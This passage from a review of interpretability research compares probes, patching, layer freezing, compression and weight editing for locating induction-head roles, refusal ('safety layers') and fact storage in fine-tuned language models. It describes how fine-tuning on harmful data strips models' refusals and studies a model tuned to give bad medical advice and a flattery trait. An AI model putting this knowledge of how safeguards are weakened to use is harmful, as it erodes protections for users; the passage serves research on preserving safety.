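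The overlap ranged from 0% to 16.66% and was highest for question answering in three of the four models. That makes sense because the answer often appears in the passage, and a head can copy it. The exception was Qwen2 0.5B, whose overlap was highest on one of the two translation datasets.

These percentages need to be compared with chance, because the sets of important heads are large. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, and 109 of them counted as important for CoQA, a question-answering dataset. An overlap of 16.66% means 19 of the 24 induction heads were in that set, but a random choice of 24 heads would include about 18 from it. The table shows the same comparison for each model's highest overlap.

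| Model and dataset | Induction heads | Important heads | Reported overlap | Heads in both sets | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, CoQA | 24 | 109 of 144 | 16.66% | 19 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, CoQA | 62 | 162 of 512 | 6.16% | 13 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2 0.5B, KDE4 translation | 33 | 116 of 336 | 7.19% | 10 | 11.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, CoQA | 61 | 227 of 1,024 | 4.34% | 12 | 13.5 |

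Even at its highest, the overlap is about what would be expected by chance, or less, and on most of the other datasets it is well below that. Llama 2 7B on SQuAD is an exception, with roughly ten shared heads when four would be expected by chance. But only 15 induction heads were detected in that model, compared with 49 to 61 in the other five tuned versions, so the figure may reflect a problem with detection.

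Li and colleagues' figures therefore don't support the idea that tuned behaviour generally depends on heads that copy literally. They are weaker evidence about heads that match on a class or a position, because a test with random tokens can miss those heads. They also cover only the tuned models, so they don't show whether fine-tuning made induction heads more or less important.

Cho, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning*, approached the question from the other side by training attention directly. Their prompts contained four labelled examples and a new sentence to label. The training objective ignored the model's answer. It looked only at heads that focused on the example labels when reading from the last token, and for each of them minimised

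$$A\sum_{i\in\text{wrong}}\alpha_i+B\sum_{i\in\text{right}}(1-\alpha_i),$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the attention on label $i$, and $A$ and $B$ set the balance between penalising attention to wrong labels and rewarding attention to right ones. Only the query and key matrices could change. With 512 training prompts per dataset, Llama 3 8B's average accuracy on eight classification datasets rose from 66.6% to 80.2%, and GPT-2 XL's from 50.1% to 67.7%.

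Better attention to labels is thus enough to produce large gains when the answer is one of the labels in the prompt. Cho and colleagues call the selected heads induction heads but define them by their attention to labels rather than by whether they copy repeated tokens, so the selection could include function-vector heads. The training could also change query and key matrices in every layer, so some of the improvement may come from earlier heads that learned to supply better inputs.

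One result on TREC, a set of questions to sort by type, is hard to explain by copying. When none of the examples in the prompt had the right label, Llama 3 8B's accuracy was 13.5% before the attention training and 68.7% afterwards. Part of the improvement must come from no longer copying wrong labels, which the training penalised. But the tuned model also beat the 55.7% it achieved with no examples, so it was getting something useful from the examples other than a label to copy.

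Ordinary training on the model's answers usually did better than training the same matrices with the attention objective. For a compressed version of Llama 3 8B, ordinary training raised accuracy from 66.0% to 78.3%, while attention training raised it to 72.5%. Across the four models in this comparison, attention training achieved between 53% and 99% of the gain from ordinary training. It also reduced performance on other datasets, but by less than ordinary training did.

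The evidence supports a role for induction-like heads in tuned behaviour when the task is to find something in the prompt and copy it, but not the general claim that fine-tuning works through induction heads. It better supports the broader claim that fine-tuning often relies on attention heads the original model already had, and that some of its effect comes from changing what those heads read. None of these studies tested the role of induction heads directly. To do so, researchers would need to disable them in both the original and tuned models, spare the function-vector heads, and check whether the gain from fine-tuning shrinks more than it does when they disable random heads.

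## Where probes, patching and layer freezing disagree

Researchers have looked for refusal with almost every method described so far, and the methods place it at different depths. In *Safety Layers of Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) identified a short run of consecutive layers in the middle of chat models as crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones, a result that several later studies build on. Li, Yao and colleagues called these layers *safety layers* and proposed freezing them during later fine-tuning, so that a developer could adapt a model without weakening its refusals.

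### Finding the safety layers

*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the two-stage search by Li, Yao and colleagues. In the first stage, Li, Yao and colleagues ran 100 harmful and 100 ordinary questions through a model and recorded the activation at each question's last token after every layer. They then compared the activations for random pairs of questions by cosine similarity. In the lowest layers, a harmful and an ordinary question were as similar as two ordinary ones. In higher layers, the mixed pairs became less similar than the ordinary pairs, and the gap levelled off after several more layers. The layers where the gap was growing gave a first estimate of the band.

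Stage two was meant to find the exact edges of the band. Li, Yao and colleagues multiplied all the weights in a range of layers by a constant, then counted how many of 731 harmless but alarming questions, such as how to kill a Python process, the model refused. With a constant above 1, adding a layer that matters for safety to the range should increase refusals, and adding an irrelevant layer should dilute the effect, so the count should peak when the range ends at the edge of the band. Baek lists the results in slides on *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*.

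| Chat model | Number of layers | Safety layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 6 to 12 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 6 to 14 |
| Gemma 2B | 18 | 6 to 11 |
| Phi-3 mini | 32 | 11 to 15 |

"Middle" is a loose description, since three of the four bands end before the halfway point.

Freezing the band reduced the damage that ordinary fine-tuning can do to refusal. The conference version of *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tuned with the band frozen kept much more of their safety than fully fine-tuned models. According to Baek, both did about as well on the new task. But freezing any seven layers leaves fewer weights for training to change. To attribute the benefit to this band in particular, researchers have to compare freezing it with freezing the same number of layers elsewhere in the model.

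### The same search with other prompts

Li, Su and colleagues repeated stage one with nine new sets of harmful questions. All four models showed the same three phases at nearly the same depths, so the gap doesn't depend on one particular set.

The gap between harmful and ordinary questions could still depend partly on wording, because the two sets came from different sources. Lee and colleagues found that word statistics alone separated two widely used prompt sets, one harmful and one ordinary, with a score of 0.992. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) found a similar gap, but also took its normal and malicious prompts from different sources. A comparison with pretrained models is more informative because both models receive the same words. Baek reports that, in the three model families with a public pretrained version,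 the gap appeared only after safety training.

Li, Su and colleagues could not replicate stage two. They could not reproduce the number of questions that the unmodified Llama 2 had refused. The original code for counting refusals was unavailable, so they used GPT-4 as a judge, whose verdicts closely matched a person's when they checked. They then tried two new sets of harmless but alarming questions. The curves for the different sets peaked at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29 in Llama 2, and at layers 13, 16 and 28 in Llama 3. Gemma's curve was too smooth to give a clear edge even on the original questions.

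*SLDR* (2026) suggests a reason. It distinguishes layers that increase refusal when strengthened from layers that reduce it. Suppose strengthening each of five consecutive layers changes the number of refusals by +30, +20, −10, +25 and −15, and the effects add up. As layers are added to the range in order, the total change is 30, 50, 40, 65 and 50, which is highest at the fourth layer. If the fourth layer adds only 5 refusals on another set of questions, the totals are 30, 50, 40, 45 and 30, which are highest at the second layer. The measured edge of the band moves by two layers even though the model is the same.

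Li, Su and colleagues found a similar dependence on prompts when they searched for safety-related weights and neurons. They measured overlap as the number of items selected with all ten prompt sets divided by the number selected with at least one. The overlap ranged from 0.28 to 0.72, and fell to between 0.14 and 0.37 after they excluded items that also mattered for ordinary questions. They conclude that current methods don't find a stable safety region. However, ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have almost nothing in common, so an overlap of 0.28 is far above chance. The results are consistent with a core set of items that all the prompt sets select, plus others that depend on the prompts.

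### Readable at many depths, restorable from one

After fine-tuning on harmful data, Lee and colleagues' six chat models mostly stopped refusing, but frozen harm probes could still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Most of that separation came from pretraining. At matching depths, probes on the original chat models had an AUROC only 0.026 to 0.043 higher than probes on their base models.

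The base models' high scores don't necessarily contradict Baek's report that pretrained models lack the gap between harmful and ordinary questions. Cosine similarity can be high even when a small component separates the two classes perfectly. For example, if harmful questions are at (10, 1) and ordinary ones at (10, −1), the angle between them is only 11 degrees, but a probe can separate them using the second number. If safety training changes that number to 5 and −5, the angle grows to 53 degrees and the probe does no better than before. A gap that appears after safety training can therefore come from enlarging a distinction already present in the base model.

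The probes also gave little guidance about depth. In the original Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, their AUROC was 0.958 at layer 9, 0.972 at layer 14, 0.971 at layer 19 and 0.965 at layer 24. The pattern across layers can differ when other kinds of prompts are compared. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared harmful prompts with harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. In a two-dimensional plot of Llama 2 7B's activations, the two groups looked distinct at layer 13 but overlapped increasingly in deeper layers. They might still be separable in other dimensions, so the overlap is weaker evidence than a drop in a probe's score would be.

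Patching gave a much sharper answer. Lee and colleagues overwrote the tuned model's whole state at one layer with the original model's, both for the prompt and for each new token. They defined the *transition depth* as the shallowest tested layer where this restored at least half of the refusals that patching could restore. In one set of three training runs on Llama 3.1 8B, it was layer 15 every time:

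| Layer patched | Harmful requests refused, range over three runs |
|---|---|
| 12 | 0% to 5% |
| 15 | 77% to 91% |
| 18 | 90% to 93% |

Setting the threshold at a quarter or three quarters instead of half gave the same layer. States taken from a harmless prompt restored almost no refusals, so not just any state from the original model produces the effect. Across the six models, the average transition depth ranged from 47% to 81% of the way through the layers. These figures are approximate because the main experiment patched only eight layers per model.

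The result at layer 12 shows how much probing and patching can disagree. After that patch, the tuned model has exactly the state the original model would have, and probes can read harm from the original's activations at layer 9. Yet the tuned model almost never refuses. Its layers just above 12 evidently fail to do something the original's layers do, and a harm probe doesn't detect that step. Similarly, in the four-layer example, a probe could read the harm signal before any layer had turned it into a refusal.

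The transition is also much deeper than the published band for Llama 3 8B, a close relative of Llama 3.1 8B. That band ends at layer 12, where patching still restores almost nothing. Both results can hold if activations for harmful and harmless prompts first diverge in layers 6 to 12 and the model turns that difference into a refusal a few layers later.

Lee and colleagues looked in four models for the last layer that writes the original model's refusal direction. This layer was above the transition depth in two models and below it in the other two. Restoring only that direction in Llama's affected layers recovered few refusals, whereas restoring the whole state recovered nearly all of them. In four models, the amount of weight change again did not match importance. With more tuning data, the bulk of the weight change moved to deeper layers, but the average transition depth stayed the same.

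Protecting the layers up to the transition depth did not reliably preserve refusal, because the change could arise in later layers instead.

To see why this is compatible with the patching result, write $R(a,b)$ for the refusal rate of a model with lower-layer weights $a$ and upper-layer weights $b$. Patching the whole state at the boundary measures

$$R(a_{\text{orig}},\,b_{\text{tuned}}),$$

where $b_{\text{tuned}}$ comes from a training run in which the lower layers could change too. Freezing the lower layers measures

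$$R(a_{\text{orig}},\,b'),$$

where $b'$ is whatever training finds when only the upper layers can change. The upper layers in $b_{\text{tuned}}$ did not need to remove refusal by themselves, because the lower layers had changed as well. $R$ can therefore be high for $b_{\text{tuned}}$ and low for $b'$. Patching shows how one finished model works, while freezing also depends on what other solutions training can reach.

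This may also explain why freezing looked more successful with ordinary data. The loss of refusal is a side effect of training on such data, and the training doesn't reward the model for losing refusal through changes in the unfrozen layers.

### Personality traits and bad medical advice

An exploratory forum study from August 2026 compared several methods on other behaviours. It used one random seed and small tests, so its figures are rough.

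The first part examined three personality traits in a chat model with 28 layers: flattery, agreeableness and risk-seeking. System prompts switched each trait on or off, and a probe at each layer learned to tell the two conditions apart. The probes worked best at layers 20 and 21. The author then compressed parts of the model to 2 bits per weight, which damages whatever they compute, and measured how often the model still chose the answer that expressed the trait. A set of science questions served as a control for general damage.

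The author estimates that the layers where probes read the traits best are about six layers from those the behaviour depended on. Only the flattery results support this figure, because compression never reduced the other two traits by more than it reduced the control score. Compressing the attention heads in layer 14 reduced flattery by 25 points more than it reduced the control score. But the largest excess came from compressing the MLP in layer 18, which reduced flattery by 53 points and the control score by 25. The probe's peak at layer 21 is seven layers from those attention heads and three from the MLP.

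Some distance between the layers that the methods identify is unsurprising, because information persists in the residual stream. The probe may also have detected the wording of the system prompt, in which case we would learn little from it about where the model produces the trait.

The second part used a version of Qwen2.5 7B fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. A search over 784 attention heads and 224 MLP slices selected 17 heads in layers 12 to 19. The author patched the original model's outputs for these heads into the tuned model. For comparison, the author removed a single direction, built from the average difference between the two models' activations on medical prompts. A judge model rated the answers to 36 new questions, with the condition that produced each answer hidden.

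| Condition | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Tuned model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Tuned model, 17 heads patched | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Tuned model, three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| Tuned model, direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |

Restoring the original outputs of 17 heads repaired nearly all of the behaviour. As with other patches of head outputs, this doesn't show that fine-tuning changed the heads themselves, and the author describes the fine-tuning as acting on an MLP matrix. The study therefore shows where a repair can be made, but not where the change began.

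Removing the direction eliminated some of the bad advice, but adding it to the original model did not install the behaviour. On 15 questions, the original model gave 14 safe answers and no unsafe ones. It gave 9 safe and 2 unsafe answers with the direction added, and 12 safe and 1 unsafe with a random direction of the same size, so hardly any of the increase in unsafe answers was specific to the direction. On a multiple-choice test, however, the direction appeared to install the behaviour. Adding it lowered the original model's preference for the safe answer from 25.1 to −0.2, while the random direction lowered it only to 19.9.

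These results are consistent if bad advice depends on the direction together with other changes. Removing the direction would then weaken the behaviour, but adding it to the original model would not be enough, because that model lacks the other changes. However, the failure may be specific to this direction. Soligo and colleagues produced misaligned answers in a larger Qwen model by adding a direction built by contrasting misaligned answers with aligned ones. The direction here is an average difference between two models, so it also contains any constant trace of the training topic, which may have little to do with bad advice.

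### Finding a fact and changing it

Researchers who edit facts in language models met a similar problem earlier. They used *causal tracing* to find the layers that carry a fact, then changed the weights in those layers. Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing identifies the best layer to edit, using GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that it could reproduce.

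Causal tracing is a form of patching within one model. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers, five in most of these experiments, and measures how much of the probability returns. A large recovery means those layers carry information about the fact.

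Hase and colleagues mainly edited facts with ROME, which rewrites one MLP matrix so that the model gives a new, false answer. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit at a given layer should work better for facts that tracing locates there. At layer 6, where ROME is usually applied, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

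Tracing may have explained little of the variation in editing success partly because there was little to explain: ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than about 3 additional percentage points of the variation. A ceiling effect is therefore unlikely to account for the whole result.

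Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model accumulates in others. Tracing shows which layers carry a fact during normal recall, whereas editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. A layer can therefore be a good place to edit even if it contributed nothing to the original answer. Similarly, fine-tuning can remove refusal through layers that patching did not identify.

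### One question for each method

In each of these cases, both results can be correct. The mistake comes from using one method's result to answer another method's question.

| Method | Question it answers | Control it needs | Common false conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | Does the original model's probe still separate the two classes in the tuned model? | A model that never had the relevant training, and a classifier that sees only words | The behaviour survived because the information did |
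| Retrained probe | Can a linear probe read the property at this layer of the tuned model? | The same probe on the original model, and labels that test for memorising | The layer with the best score produces the behaviour |
| Activation comparison | How far did fine-tuning move the activations at this layer? | A copy of the model tuned on the same prompts with ordinary answers | The layer that moved most causes the behaviour |
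| Scaling or compressing layers | Does the behaviour change when these layers are stronger, weaker or less precise? | An unrelated task, and several sets of prompts | These layers exist to produce the behaviour |
| Removing a direction | Does the behaviour depend on this direction? | Another direction whose removal changes the activations equally | The direction is the whole mechanism |
| Adding a direction | Can this direction produce the behaviour? | A random direction of the same size, and a test with freely written answers | Fine-tuning produced the behaviour in the same way |
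| Patching original states into the tuned model | From which depth can the tuned model's later layers complete the original behaviour? | States from an unrelated prompt, and patches in the opposite direction | Fine-tuning changed this layer, so protecting it will protect the behaviour |
| Freezing layers | Can training change the behaviour without changing these layers? | An equal number of frozen layers elsewhere | If the behaviour changes anyway, the frozen layers play no part in it |
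| Editing weights | Can a change to this layer's weights alter the answer? | The same edit at other layers | The edited layer stored the original information |
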